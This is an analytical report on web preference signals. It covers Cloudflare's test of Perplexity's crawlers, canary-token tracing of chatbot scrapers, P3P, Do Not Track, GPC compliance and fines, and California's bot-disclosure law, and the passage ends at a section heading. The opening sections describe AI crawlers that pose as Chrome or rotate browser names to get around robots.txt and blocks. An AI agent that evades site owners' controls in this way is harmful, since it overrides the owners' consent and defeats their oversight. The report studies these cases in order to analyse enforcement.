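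Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* how Cloudflare tested the complaint. Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had listed and no page linked to, banned all bots in robots.txt, and blocked Perplexity's named crawlers. Perplexity's assistant still gave detailed answers about the sites. The paper reports that after a site turned away the named crawler, it received requests with a user-agent string for Chrome on a Mac, from addresses not on Perplexity's published list. When Cloudflare blocked these requests too, the assistant's answers became less detailed, which suggests that the disguised requests had been supplying the detail.

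Cloudflare attributed 20 to 25 million requests a day across its network to Perplexity's declared crawler and another 3 to 6 million to the disguised one. If those estimates are right, the disguised crawler made between 11% and 23% of Perplexity's requests.

Corral and colleagues then ran the same test on ChatGPT. Its page-fetcher read robots.txt and stopped. When they removed the ban from robots.txt but served the fetcher a block page, it stopped again and sent no disguised requests. The test took place four months before OpenAI withdrew its promise that the bot would obey robots.txt.

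Perplexity rejected the accusation. Daring Fireball (2025) quotes its statement, which said that Cloudflare either wanted publicity or had mistaken the traffic of BrowserBase, a company that runs cloud browsers for AI agents, for Perplexity's. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reports that Perplexity said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, which would be at most 1.5% of the disguised traffic Cloudflare had counted. iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* reports that Perplexity also argued that its assistant visits pages to answer users' questions and that Cloudflare's systems cannot distinguish such an assistant from a malicious scraper.

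The reply gives good reason to doubt the figure of 3 to 6 million. Cloudflare says only that it recognised the disguised crawler through "machine learning and network signals", so nobody outside the company can check the count.

The BrowserBase explanation is a much weaker answer to the test on the new domains. Hardly anyone else had a reason to visit those sites, and Perplexity's assistant had information from them. If BrowserBase fetched the pages, it was presumably doing so for Perplexity. The argument that the bot was answering users' questions doesn't help much either. It may excuse Perplexity-User from obeying robots.txt, but these sites had also blocked that bot by name. A bot that returns identifying itself as Chrome after being blocked prevents the owner from enforcing the block, even if it is answering a user's question.

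Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Amazon has since sued Perplexity over agents that allegedly posed as human users.

### Tracing a chatbot's sources with planted facts

Cloudflare could watch Perplexity's requests because it carries the traffic of so many sites. Researchers without that access can use a chatbot's answers to infer which crawler collected the information. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each site contained ten facts that changed from one visitor to the next. One crawler might read that Alice came from New York, while another read that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later answered "Los Angeles", the page had probably reached it through the second crawler.

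Seiden and colleagues treated requests with the same user-agent string and network as coming from one visitor, and showed that visitor the same facts each time. They submitted the sites to Google, Bing and Brave, waited two months for crawlers to find them, and then asked 22 chatbots about each site in March and April 2026. They also asked a follow-up question about whether the chatbot had found other versions of the site. Eighteen chatbots repeated planted facts. The other four, including DeepSeek, returned nothing from the sites.

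A chatbot might also produce a planted fact by chance when it makes up an answer. Each site had 592 different visitors on average, and the smallest pool of possible values held 4,761, so an answer picked at random from that pool would match some visitor's version about one time in eight. Seiden and colleagues therefore ignored any match that rested on a single fact. Two random answers would both match the same visitor's version about one time in 38,000 (592 ÷ 4,761²).

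Six of the 18 chatbots repeated facts that the sites had shown only to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers. They were Baidu's ERNIE, xAI's Grok, Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen, Reka and Solar. Kimi repeated facts shown to visitors using many different browser names, and Seiden and colleagues infer that it rotates through a long list of names, possibly to avoid detection. The planted facts do not show who ran the software that collected them. A chatbot's developer could have run it or bought the pages from a scraping service like those TollBit tested.

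Perplexity was not one of the six. This doesn't contradict Cloudflare, which reported disguised requests after sites had blocked Perplexity's named crawlers. Seiden and colleagues never set up such a block, so they would have missed a crawler that disguises itself only after being blocked.

Ten of the 18 chatbots repeated facts that the sites had shown to search engines' crawlers, such as Googlebot and Brave's crawler. These crawler visits were genuine. The "Googlebot" visits came from Google's own network, so the chatbots had most likely taken the pages from search results. Anthropic's use of Brave for Claude was already public knowledge, but Seiden and colleagues found no public record that Perplexity or Qwen used pages collected by Googlebot. A site's owner can therefore lose control of a page even when every crawler gives its true name. Blocking the AI company's own bots would not keep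 the page out of the chatbot's answers, and the owner might have to leave the search engine as well.

In the last part of the study, Seiden and colleagues took ten of the sites offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file banning all bots. They questioned the chatbots again one week and two weeks later. Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned content under both conditions. They credit only Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, with respecting both signals.

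Seiden and colleagues caution that caching, rather than 12 chatbots ignoring robots.txt, may explain this result. Crawlers had collected the pages before the ban, and the chatbots or the search engines behind them may have kept copies. For the sites that were offline, a stored copy is the only plausible source. For the sites with a ban, the planted facts cannot show whether an answer came from a stored copy or a new visit, because a crawler that broke the ban would have received the same facts as on its first visit. A page whose text keeps changing, like the one TollBit used to measure caching, would show the difference. So would a ban in place before any crawler arrived, which Seiden and colleagues leave for future work.

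## P3P and Do Not Track: privacy signals without enforcement

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) let a visitor's browser evaluate a website's privacy practices from what the site declared about them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's standards, started work on P3P in 1997 and published it in 2002. Hardly anyone reads ordinary privacy policies. *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Cranor, 2013) cites an estimate that reading each visited site's policy just once a year would take a person 244 hours. Cranor, a computer scientist, helped to design P3P so that software could read policies for people.

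A full P3P policy was a long file, but a site could also send a summary, called a compact policy, along with its cookies. The summary used short codes from a fixed list. PHY meant the site collected physical contact details such as names and addresses, and IND meant it might keep data indefinitely. TELo meant it might telephone people to sell them things unless they opted out.

Microsoft's Internet Explorer, then the most popular browser, was the only major one to make much use of the codes. Its default setting mostly affected third-party cookies, which companies set through adverts or buttons on other people's sites and can use to track people across sites. The browser blocked such a cookie if it came without a compact policy, or if the codes meant that the company used personal information without offering a choice. Advertising networks therefore had a strong reason to post codes, which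 Cranor reports they widely did, but much less reason to make them accurate.

### What the codes contained

Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and used a program to check them for nonexistent codes, contradictory codes and missing required codes. They found errors on 11,176 sites, or 34%. Internet Explorer's default setting would have rejected only 263 of these faulty policies, so about 98% let cookies through.

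The browser would also have blocked very few of the policies without errors, just 118 of the remaining 21,963. In practice, it checked little more than whether a site had posted something.

Some of the faulty sites shared a host, such as the free web host Tripod, and counting each domain once lowers the error rate to 24%. But the program could only detect formal errors in the codes, so it missed false statements that were correctly coded. One technical blog had published a set of codes that it said would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting", and 4,360 sites used that same set. It contained no formal errors, so the 34% includes none of those sites. Leon and colleagues checked 30 of them by hand. They could find no ordinary privacy policy on 15, and none of the policies on the other 15 properly matched the codes.

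Microsoft had contributed to the problem by recommending the codes "CAO PSA OUR" on its support website to developers whose cookies the browser was blocking on pages split into frames. The set omits two required types of code, and 2,756 sites had copied it. TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals, had certified 391 of the sites with compact policies, but 34% of those also had errors. TRUSTe acknowledged that it did not routinely check P3P.

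### AMZN, HONK and "This is not a P3P policy!"

Some large companies posted codes that meant nothing. The entire compact policy was "AMZN" at Amazon, "IMDB" at its film database IMDb, and "HONK" at Facebook in 2009. Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013) explains why this worked. A site declared each use of data by including a code for it, and a browser that followed the standard ignored codes it did not recognise. A policy containing only invented codes therefore counted as a promise not to use the cookie for anything.

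After Leon and colleagues published their findings, Facebook replaced its P3P policy with a statement that it did not have one. Cubrilovic (2012), in *Facebook and many other sites also bypass Internet Explorer privacy controls*, quotes Facebook's explanation that W3C had suspended work on P3P and that most modern browsers did not fully support it. Google's policy began "This is not a P3P policy!" Cubrilovic estimated that almost 500 of the 10,000 most popular sites were sending invalid policies in February 2012.

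Microsoft publicly accused Google of bypassing its users' privacy settings that month. MarTech's *Google: “Impractical” To Comply With IE’s P3P Privacy Controls* reprints Google's reply, in which Google said P3P was incompatible with newer features such as Facebook's Like button and signing in to other sites with a Google account. Google also pointed out that Microsoft's msn.com and live.com had faulty codes. By then, Amazon had switched to codes that looked valid, but wrote in its full policy that the format's "binary limitations" kept it from describing its practices adequately.

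The complaint about the format has some merit. A compact policy lumps together everything a site collects, so a company that shares anonymous preferences but never shares addresses appears to share both. Cranor thinks Internet Explorer would probably have blocked Facebook's cookies if Facebook had described its practices in the codes. But Facebook and Google could have sent no policy and accepted that the browser would block their cookies. The English sentences they sent instead would not have misled a person, but compact policies are meant for browsers, and Internet Explorer treated the sentences as a promise not to track.

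Microsoft later added an option to reject any policy with undefined codes, but left it off by default. Turning it on for everyone would have stopped "HONK", but a site could still have copied the well-formed codes on the blog.

False codes could have had legal consequences. Leon and colleagues note that regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that consumers could expect to rely on a P3P policy, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already acted against companies whose ordinary privacy policies were deceptive. Yet Cranor found that no regulator had publicly brought a case over P3P by June 2012. Customers sued Amazon in March 2011, but a judge dismissed the case that December, largely because the customers had not alleged any harm. The judge let one claim in a revised complaint go ahead in June 2012. A program could find thousands of false policies, but for a decade this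 led to no penalty.

### Do Not Track, from 2009 to 2025

Do Not Track was much simpler than P3P. The user's browser added one line, "DNT: 1", to each request, asking the site not to track the user. Like robots.txt, it signaled a preference, but it went from users to websites.

PPC Land traces Do Not Track to a Firefox add-on that the researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built in July 2009. At the time, people who wanted to avoid targeted adverts had to opt out with each advertising company, which stored the choice in a cookie. If they later deleted their cookies to protect their privacy, they lost the opt-outs too.

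The FTC called for a do-not-track system in December 2010. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that took part in the later negotiations, described the proposal as a possible alternative to regulation. Adding the signal to a browser was easy, and in Firefox it took 30 lines of code, according to Mozilla's *DNT*. Firefox, Safari and Internet Explorer offered it in 2011. That September, W3C set up a working group of advertisers, publishers, browser makers and privacy advocates to decide how sites should respond to the signal.

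At first the advertising industry appeared willing to cooperate. In February 2012 its main trade group, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), promised at a White House event to add the browser signal to its opt-out programme, provided users had actively chosen to send it.

Three months later, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that this expressed Microsoft's choice, not the user's, and in October the DAA said that its members did not have to honour it. Roy Fielding, an editor of W3C's draft standard, wrote a rule that made Apache, a widely used web server, discard the signal when it came from Internet Explorer 10.

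The advertisers were right that a default signal reveals little about what a particular person wants. If everyone using a browser sends it, a site can't tell which of them care about being tracked. Leaving the signal off by default reveals just as little. Most people who never open the settings haven't agreed to tracking, yet the advertisers willingly treated the missing signal as permission.

The working group also disagreed about what "tracking" meant. Under the DAA's programme, companies stopped showing targeted adverts to people who opted out but could still collect data about them. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013) discusses this programme under the heading "Do Not Target". Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting the data too. In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the DAA's proposed text as the basis for the standard, and the DAA left that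 September.

Yahoo, one of the few large companies that had honoured the signal, stopped in spring 2014, saying that no effective industry-wide standard had emerged. W3C published a proposed standard in August 2015, and its *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) reports that every major browser could by then send the signal. Websites still did not act on it. W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019, and its *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* gives insufficient deployment as a reason for abandoning the standard.

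Apple removed the setting from Safari that year. Firefox kept it until version 135, released on 4 February 2025 (Mozilla, *Firefox Release Notes*, 2025). Mozilla said that many sites ignored the signal because the law typically did not require them to respect it (SC Media, *Mozilla retires ‘Do Not Track’ option from Firefox browser*). Firefox users can still send Global Privacy Control, a similar signal backed by law in some places.

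### What honouring the signal would have involved

In W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), the group eventually defined tracking as collecting data about a particular user's activity "across multiple distinct contexts" and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context where the activity took place. A context is roughly all the sites that one company controls.

Suppose someone with the signal switched on reads an article on a news site that carries adverts from an outside network. The news site is allowed to record the visit and use it later to choose adverts or articles for that reader, because the reader meant to visit the site. The network is allowed to count how often the reader has seen an advert, bill the advertiser and look for fraud. It needs the reader's consent to add the article to a profile and use that profile to choose adverts on other sites.

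EFF opposed this version because it thought companies could use the exceptions to continue wholesale tracking. A company could also disregard the signal altogether, though W3C asked any site that did so to notify the browser and give its reasons in its privacy policy.

### Whether websites changed their behaviour

The best direct test of Do Not Track came in 2012, when Balebako and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared six tools for avoiding targeted adverts. They gave browsers different histories and checked whether the browsers received different text adverts. Opt-out cookies and tools that blocked advertising companies worked, but the Do Not Track signal did not. The experiment was small, and because it measured only the adverts, it could not detect whether a company that stopped targeting them was still collecting the data.

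Later evidence comes mostly from browser makers and privacy groups, who describe the same outcome but don't publish a compliance rate. WebKit's *Intelligent Tracking Prevention 2.1*, an announcement from Apple, says that the "vast majority" of websites never changed their behaviour for people who turned on Do Not Track. Apple was also promoting its own anti-tracking technology there, but W3C, which had no such product, also found little adoption.

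Many users did not realise that Do Not Track was only a voluntary signal. The security company Duo reports a 2019 DuckDuckGo survey in which 41% of Americans who had deliberately switched it on did not know this. The margin of error was about nine percentage points, which implies only about 120 respondents. Even so, a fair number of people evidently believed the setting protected them when it did not, and some of them might otherwise have installed a tool that worked.

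### California's disclosure law

California responded with AB 370, a law that took effect in January 2014. It covers commercial websites and online services that collect personal information about people's activities over time and across sites. They must explain in their privacy policies how they respond to Do Not Track signals, or link to a programme that offers users a choice about such tracking. They must also say whether other companies may collect such information through their sites.

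AB 370 does not require anyone to honour the Do Not Track signal. A company can comply by stating that it does not respond to the signal, without changing anything else. The law makes it riskier to promise to honour the signal and then ignore it, but most companies had no reason to make that promise.

In Milgrom's model of disclosure, a law like AB 370 could still have worked, because customers would punish companies that admitted to ignoring the signal, but only if they noticed the admission. In DuckDuckGo's survey, five years after the law took effect, 77% of American adults did not know that Google, Facebook and Twitter ignored Do Not Track. The information was in privacy policies, and P3P had been invented because it was difficult to get people to read those.

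### Why both schemes failed

The lack of an agreed meaning explains some of the delay. Computerworld's *'Do not track'?* reports that the sites that responded to the signal interpreted it in different ways, so an advertising company that wanted to comply in 2012 could not have been sure what to stop doing. But W3C had a detailed definition by August 2015, and hardly anyone adopted it. EFF published a stricter and clearer policy that month, with support from the publisher Medium and DuckDuckGo among others, but the big advertising companies did not adopt that either. P3P also had a definition for every code from the start.

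Microsoft's default probably did more damage, because it could make compliance much more expensive. Suppose targeting adds $1 to the revenue from every 1,000 adverts. If 5% of users send the signal, honouring it costs a company an average of 5 cents per 1,000 adverts. If browser defaults raise that share to 50%, the cost rises to 50 cents. A company might accept the smaller loss to avoid regulation but not the larger one.

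However, companies could have ignored the signal from Internet Explorer and honoured it from Firefox and Safari, whose users had to switch it on themselves. Few companies did. Around the time Microsoft announced its default, Cranor had already found that few websites acted on the signal. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015 and the industry did not return, although this is not a clean test because the negotiations had broken down by then and the threat of federal regulation had receded.

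The lack of a penalty is the most convincing explanation, and the only one of these that also accounts for P3P. Companies took part in both schemes while they expected regulation and lost interest when the pressure eased. Cranor writes that the pressure had eased and companies had lost interest in P3P by the time W3C published it in 2002. A legal duty to honour Do Not Track would also have made the other problems easier to solve. Advertisers facing fines would have wanted a clear definition, and they could not have escaped the duty by leaving a working group.

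### From asking to blocking

Do Not Track could even make its users slightly easier to track. A company can recognise a browser without cookies by combining details such as its version, language and screen size, a technique called fingerprinting. Suppose 1,000 visitors have browsers that look identical except that 100 of them have Do Not Track turned on. A tracker that ignores the request can still use it to narrow each of those people down to a group of 100, which adds log₂(1,000/100), or about 3.3 bits, of identifying information. In its *Safari 12.1 Release Notes*, Apple gave this risk as its reason for removing the setting. If every browser had sent the signal by default, it would not have helped identify anyone, but the advertisers' objection that it expressed no individual choice would then have applied to every user.

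EFF and Apple turned to blocking instead. EFF's browser extension Privacy Badger blocks outside companies that appear to track the user across several sites, unless they commit to EFF's Do Not Track policy. This gives companies a reason to commit, much as Internet Explorer gave them a reason to post P3P codes, but EFF still has to trust that the companies that commit are telling the truth.

Safari's system, which Apple introduced in 2017 and turned on for everyone, restricts the cookies of companies it classifies as able to track people across sites, without relying on those companies' promises. WebKit reports that some trackers tried to get around it by storing their identifiers in the cookies of the site the user was visiting, where several trackers could read them, while others misused the browser's cache. In 2019 Apple responded by limiting cookies created by scripts on a page to seven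 days and rechecking suspicious cached files after a week.

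## Global Privacy Control: a similar signal backed by law

Global Privacy Control (GPC) works almost exactly like Do Not Track. When the setting is on, the browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request and gives scripts on the page the same information. *Technical Report* (2025) credits the proposal to the researchers Ashkan Soltani and Sebastian Zimmeck, who worked with Mozilla, EFF, The New York Times and others. It also names four US states whose laws required businesses to respect GPC in November 2025: California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey. *Navigating Global Privacy Control’s Not-So-Simple Implementation* counts ten by the end of that year, including states that require sites to honour GPC or a similar signal.

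Most of the evidence comes from California, where the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets residents opt out of the sale or sharing of their personal information. A sale is any transfer for money or something else of value. Sharing means passing data on for adverts based on a person's activity across different sites, even if nobody pays. The *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) from the state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), requires a business that receives a GPC signal to treat it as a valid opt-out for that browser or device. The business may not demand more information from the user first.

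The law covers only businesses that earn at least $25 million a year, trade in the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or make at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. These businesses may still collect data for themselves and pass it to "service providers", companies whose contracts forbid them to use it for their own purposes.

### How a crawler checks for an opt-out

A site that carries adverts has to tell outside companies what the visitor chose, and many do this with a short code that any script on the page can read. The oldest format, the US Privacy String, has four characters. "1YNN" means the site told the visitor about the right to opt out and the visitor has not used it. After a GPC signal, the third character should change to Y. A crawler can therefore load a page, read the code, reload the page with the signal on, and check whether that character has changed.

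Hausladen, Wang, Zimmeck and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, ran this test on 11,708 sites in December 2023, February 2024 and April 2024. They looked for four kinds of opt-out record, including the US Privacy String, the more complicated Global Privacy Platform (GPP) String that replaced it, and a cookie from OneTrust, a company that sells consent software. They counted only sites that had at least one of these records and showed evidence of selling or sharing data. In December, 44% of these sites opted the visitor out in every format they used, compared with 43% in February and 45% in April.

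About two thirds of the sites that seemed to sell or share data had none of the four records, so the rates leave them out. Some may have complied in a way the crawler could not recognise.

One company's mistake can also change the totals. Raptive, which handles GPP Strings for many publishers, had put its check for GPC in a script that ran too late on a new visitor's first page, so all 192 Raptive sites in the crawl failed the test. Raptive fixed the bug when Hausladen and colleagues reported it. Counting those sites as compliant raises the opt-out rate for GPP Strings in April 2024 from 15% to 36%, and would raise the overall rate from 45% to at most 51%.

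### Whether compliance rose

The US Privacy String has the longest series of measurements. Hausladen and colleagues cite an earlier crawl from August 2022 in which 12% of sites respected GPC. Their own rates for this string were 39%, 46% and 44%. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, repeated the test from California in August 2025 and found that 46.6% of 1,310 sites respected GPC.

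These crawls used different lists of sites, so a gap of a few points between them means little. The rise from 12% to around 40% is probably too large to be explained by the different lists. The rate has hardly changed since early 2024.

Much of the GPP String's apparent improvement, from 15% in April 2024 to 47.2% in August 2025, is not real. The Raptive correction alone raises the starting figure to 36%. Aziz and Wilson also used a looser test, which a site could pass using a copy of the old US Privacy String inside its GPP String.

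*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes GPC compliance as "improving steadily, albeit slowly". The figures are better evidence that the improvement is slow than that it is steady.

### After the site records the opt-out

The opt-out code is itself a declaration, from the site to its advertisers, and it often doesn't reach them. In Aziz and Wilson's baseline crawl, 82.7% of advertisers never received either kind of string. They also counted tracking pixels, invisible images that report a visit to an outside company. Across three ways of opting out, including GPC, only 5–7% of sites stopped loading the pixels entirely, while 29–38% loaded as many as before or more.

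This does not prove that those sites broke the law. The CCPA does not ban cookies or pixels, and the company behind a pixel may be a service provider under a contract that outsiders cannot read. A crawler can also miss violations, because it cannot detect data that a site sends from its own servers or what an advertiser does with data it already holds.

For *Opted Out, Yet Tracked* (2022), researchers created artificial users with distinct interests, let advertisers observe those interests, opted the users out through consent tools, and recorded what advertisers then bid to show them adverts. Aziz and Wilson report that in most cases, bids for users in California who had opted out were statistically indistinguishable from bids for those who had not. The experiment did not test GPC itself and predates California's first GPC fine.

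### GPC and Do Not Track on the same sites

*PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) comes closest to isolating what the law adds. In mid-2025, the team visited the same 915 sites from California with different browser settings, including GPC and Do Not Track. Based on revenue and type of organisation, they classified 552 sites as covered by the CCPA and 363 as not covered. The table gives the reduction in targeting cookies from outside companies, compared with an ordinary visit.

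| Browser setting | Sites the CCPA covers | Sites it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party cookies blocked | 1% | 20% |
| Do Not Track | 8% | 23% |
| GPC | 41% | 34% |
| uBlock Origin, a tracker blocker | 87% | 93% |

The first row, blocking third-party cookies, is the baseline. Such blocking directly stops only cookies stored under an outside company's own domain, about a tenth of those counted here, so the 20% drop on uncovered sites was probably due in part to ordinary variation between visits. That variation would affect the other rows too. Compared with the baseline, Do Not Track reduced cookies by a further 7 percentage points on covered sites and 3 on uncovered ones, and GPC reduced them by a further 40 and 14.

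Dawoud and colleagues judge Do Not Track more favorably, concluding that websites still respect it because it reduced the total number of targeting cookies by 38%. But blocking third-party cookies reduced the same total by about a third, so most of the 38% probably has a cause other than websites respecting the signal.

The contrast is sharper in the covered sites' privacy policies, a third of which say that the site does not honour Do Not Track, as California's disclosure law allows. Only 0.2% say that the site does not honour GPC, which would amount to admitting a violation of the law, and 28.7% promise to honour it.

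Those promises are not very reliable. Of 110 covered sites that made the promise and set targeting cookies both with and without GPC, 43 showed no reduction in those cookies. This group excludes sites that removed every targeting cookie, so it makes the promises look somewhat less reliable than they are. The 43 sites are 28% of all 151 that made the promise and had cookie data.

### Fines since 2022

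By August 2026, California had brought at least five cases involving GPC. Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) listed them for CalPrivacy's board in *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*. Two more followed in November. De La Torre (2026) describes one in *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement*, and CalPrivacy (2026) announced the other in *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*. The sum for Disney comes from *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*.

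| Date | Company | Payment | Alleged conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million | Ignored GPC and did not disclose that it sold data through trackers |
| July 2025 | Healthline | $1.55 million | Shared health-related browsing data after people opted out; its cookie banner falsely claimed to disable tracking |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply | $1.35 million | Violations involving GPC |
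| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million | Violations involving GPC |
| March 2026 | PlayOn Sports | $1.1 million | Violations involving GPC |
| November 2026 | Polaris | $910,986 | Ignored browser signals; its "Decline All" button set off a Meta tracking pixel |
| November 2026 | Hertz | $1.55 million | Failed to process opt-out signals and made opting out needlessly difficult |

The orders increasingly come with conditions. Hertz must test its opt-outs every quarter and publish how many arrived through browser signals. The same day, in a separate privacy case, CalPrivacy gave the clothing retailer Filson 30 days to stop selling device data to advertising technology companies or sharing it with them until it could certify compliance. Such an order could do more damage than the fine to a company that depends on targeted adverts.

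Since 1 January 2026, sites have also had to confirm to visitors that they honoured the signal. Grigsby (2026), in *GPC Opt Out*, found many of the resulting banners so confusing that he wondered whether the confusion was deliberate. Still, an ordinary user can notice and report a missing confirmation.

It is too early to tell whether the recent fines have changed much. Aziz and Wilson tested GPC in August 2025, after only two of the seven cases. In a March 2026 audit by the privacy company webXray, 55% of the sites checked set advertising cookies despite the opt-out signal, according to PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies*. That figure counts cookies, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier rates, and webXray sells its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations. 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out* reports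 that all three companies disputed or took issue with the audit.

### Businesses' objections

The usual defence is that the failures are accidents. Dinzeo (2024), in *Most Companies Don't Honor Privacy Opt-Outs*, quotes the view that companies want to honour GPC but their systems are broken. There is decent evidence for this, including Raptive's bug. Hausladen and colleagues also found 41 sites owned by the newspaper publisher Lee Enterprises that failed in December, passed in February and failed again in April, a pattern that seems unlikely to be deliberate.

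A company loses nothing when a bug makes it ignore opt-outs, so its staff have little reason to look for one. Raptive learned about its bug from outside researchers. Fines give companies a reason to test for these bugs. CalPrivacy says companies cannot "shift responsibility to others" and must make sure that opt-outs are passed along and honoured.

Another complaint is that a web page loads its parts one by one, so trackers may start before the consent software has determined what the visitor wants. This is a real problem for cookie banners, but Christo Wilson pointed out at the CalPrivacy session that it is a poor excuse for ignoring GPC, because the signal is available as soon as the page starts to load, before any tracker runs.

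Businesses also face several state laws and several formats for recording the same choice. The GPP String's California section alone has 13 fields. Companies could avoid some of the legal complexity by honouring GPC for every visitor, although they would give up revenue in states that don't require this. The complexity of the formats is a better excuse for failing to record opt-outs. In April 2024, 68% of sites with OneTrust's cookie recorded the opt-out in it, far above the rate for GPP Strings even after the Raptive correction. OneTrust handles the cookie for its customers, whereas a GPP String is hard to set up correctly.

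### How much the penalties explain

The fines look too small and rare to explain the observed level of compliance. The seven fines total $10.4 million over a little more than four years. Hausladen and colleagues estimate that the law covered at least 4,465 of the sites in their first crawl. If half of those ignored GPC, the fines average about $1,100 per offending site per year. A large publisher could easily earn more than that by ignoring the signal. The average understates the risk for well-known brands, which regulators seem to prefer as targets, and it leaves out legal fees and bad publicity.

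The timing also suggests that the rise in compliance had causes besides the size of the fines. Most of the measured rise came between August 2022 and early 2024, when Sephora was the only company on California's list. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, the Sephora settlement established that ignoring GPC violates the CCPA. Companies and their software suppliers may have responded more to that clarification than to the $1.2 million fine.

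GPC also requires less of sites than many privacy advocates wanted from Do Not Track. A site can honour it and still collect its own data and measure its adverts through service providers. The law also gives regulators an obvious defendant, the business whose site the user visited. An investigator can identify that business and load its site. Do Not Track, by contrast, was aimed largely at advertising networks that most users had never heard of.

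A clear and limited definition is not enough by itself, since P3P had one and Do Not Track eventually did too. On sites outside the CCPA, which have no legal duty to honor GPC, the signal removed 14 percentage points more cookies than the baseline, compared with 40 on covered sites. The duty may therefore account for about 26 of the 40 points, but this estimate is rough because covered sites tend to be larger and more commercial. Some of the 14 points probably also depend on the law, because uncovered sites can use consent software built for covered ones. No available comparison separates the effect of the threat of a fine from that of the duty itself.

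### Browsers from January 2027

From January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act will require browsers to offer an easy-to-use opt-out signal. Brave, DuckDuckGo and Firefox already do, but *SoK* reports that Chrome added support only in 2026. Before that, Chrome users had to install an extension or change browsers to send GPC. On 4 December, CalPrivacy (2026) opened a formal comment period on new rules for opt-out signals.

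The act will probably make honouring GPC more expensive, because more people will send it. Advertisers could refuse to honour Internet Explorer's default Do Not Track signal, but covered businesses cannot legally refuse GPC. If they keep complying as the cost rises, that will be better evidence that penalties work than anything measured while few people used the signal.

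## Laws that require bots to say they are bots

California's legislature passed a bot-disclosure law, SB 1001, in 2018, amid concern that automated accounts had spread propaganda before the 2016 presidential election. It took effect on 1 July 2019. The law is harder to enforce than Global Privacy Control because the people behind deceptive bot accounts rarely give their names, whereas the state's privacy regulator can visit a business's website and check how it responds to the Global Privacy Control signal.

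### What SB 1001 prohibits

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Someone who schedules their own posts is therefore not running a bot, and someone who writes half of an account's posts and has a language model write the rest probably isn't either.

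SB 1001 does not ban every bot that poses as a person. An operator breaks the law only by using a bot to communicate online with someone in California under all of these conditions:

- The operator intends to mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity.
- The operator does so in order to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
- The deception is meant to encourage a sale or purchase, or to influence a vote in an election.

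An operator who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable.

The condition about content excludes many cases. Suppose a shop's chatbot calls itself Emma, lets customers think it is a person, and truthfully tells them that a coat is waterproof. The shop may not have violated SB 1001, because it misled customers only about whether they were talking to a person.

The law covers only bots meant to influence sales or votes, which excludes some of the bots that worried its supporters. Techwire's *Senate OKs Bill Targeting Social Media Bots* cites 600 Russian-linked bots that spread divisive misinformation after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Those bots were apparently not selling anything, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove they were meant to influence a vote.

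The act's ban applies to any public-facing website or app, including a small forum. EFF took the law to apply only to large platforms because the act defines an "online platform" as a site or app with at least 10 million monthly US visitors. But that term appears only in a clause specifying that the law imposes no duty on platforms' service providers.

### How platforms avoided a duty to label bots

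The first drafts were much broader. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) describes a March 2018 version that covered any undisclosed bot used to mislead people, whatever the purpose. Platforms with at least 50 million monthly US visitors would have had to let users report suspected bots. Within 72 hours of a report, the platform would have had to investigate and decide whether to label or remove the account. It would also have had to send regular reports to the state's Attorney General. The committee doubted that platforms would act on their own, because their success depends largely on how many active users they appear to have.

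The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed the bill. Techwire reports that Senator Robert Hertzberg, the bill's author, removed a requirement that platforms identify bots after critics said it would burden website operators.

EFF was more worried about the platforms' users. In a letter opposing the bill, EFF (2018) predicted that trolls would report real people as bots, and that platforms would label or remove the accounts because this was easier than investigating. It had seen people abuse copyright takedown notices in a similar way. It also pointed out that the draft gave platforms three days to identify a bot, even though the draft defined a bot as software that a reasonable person could not recognise as artificial. EFF later added that a system that flags unusual typing could mistake a disabled person using speech-to-text for a bot. That person might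 then have to prove their identity, and so lose their anonymity, to get the label removed.

Hertzberg had also agreed in April 2018 to have the bill presume that anyone who used a bot without disclosing it intended to mislead. The final act contains no such presumption, so a prosecutor has to prove that intent.

### Who could enforce it, and against whom

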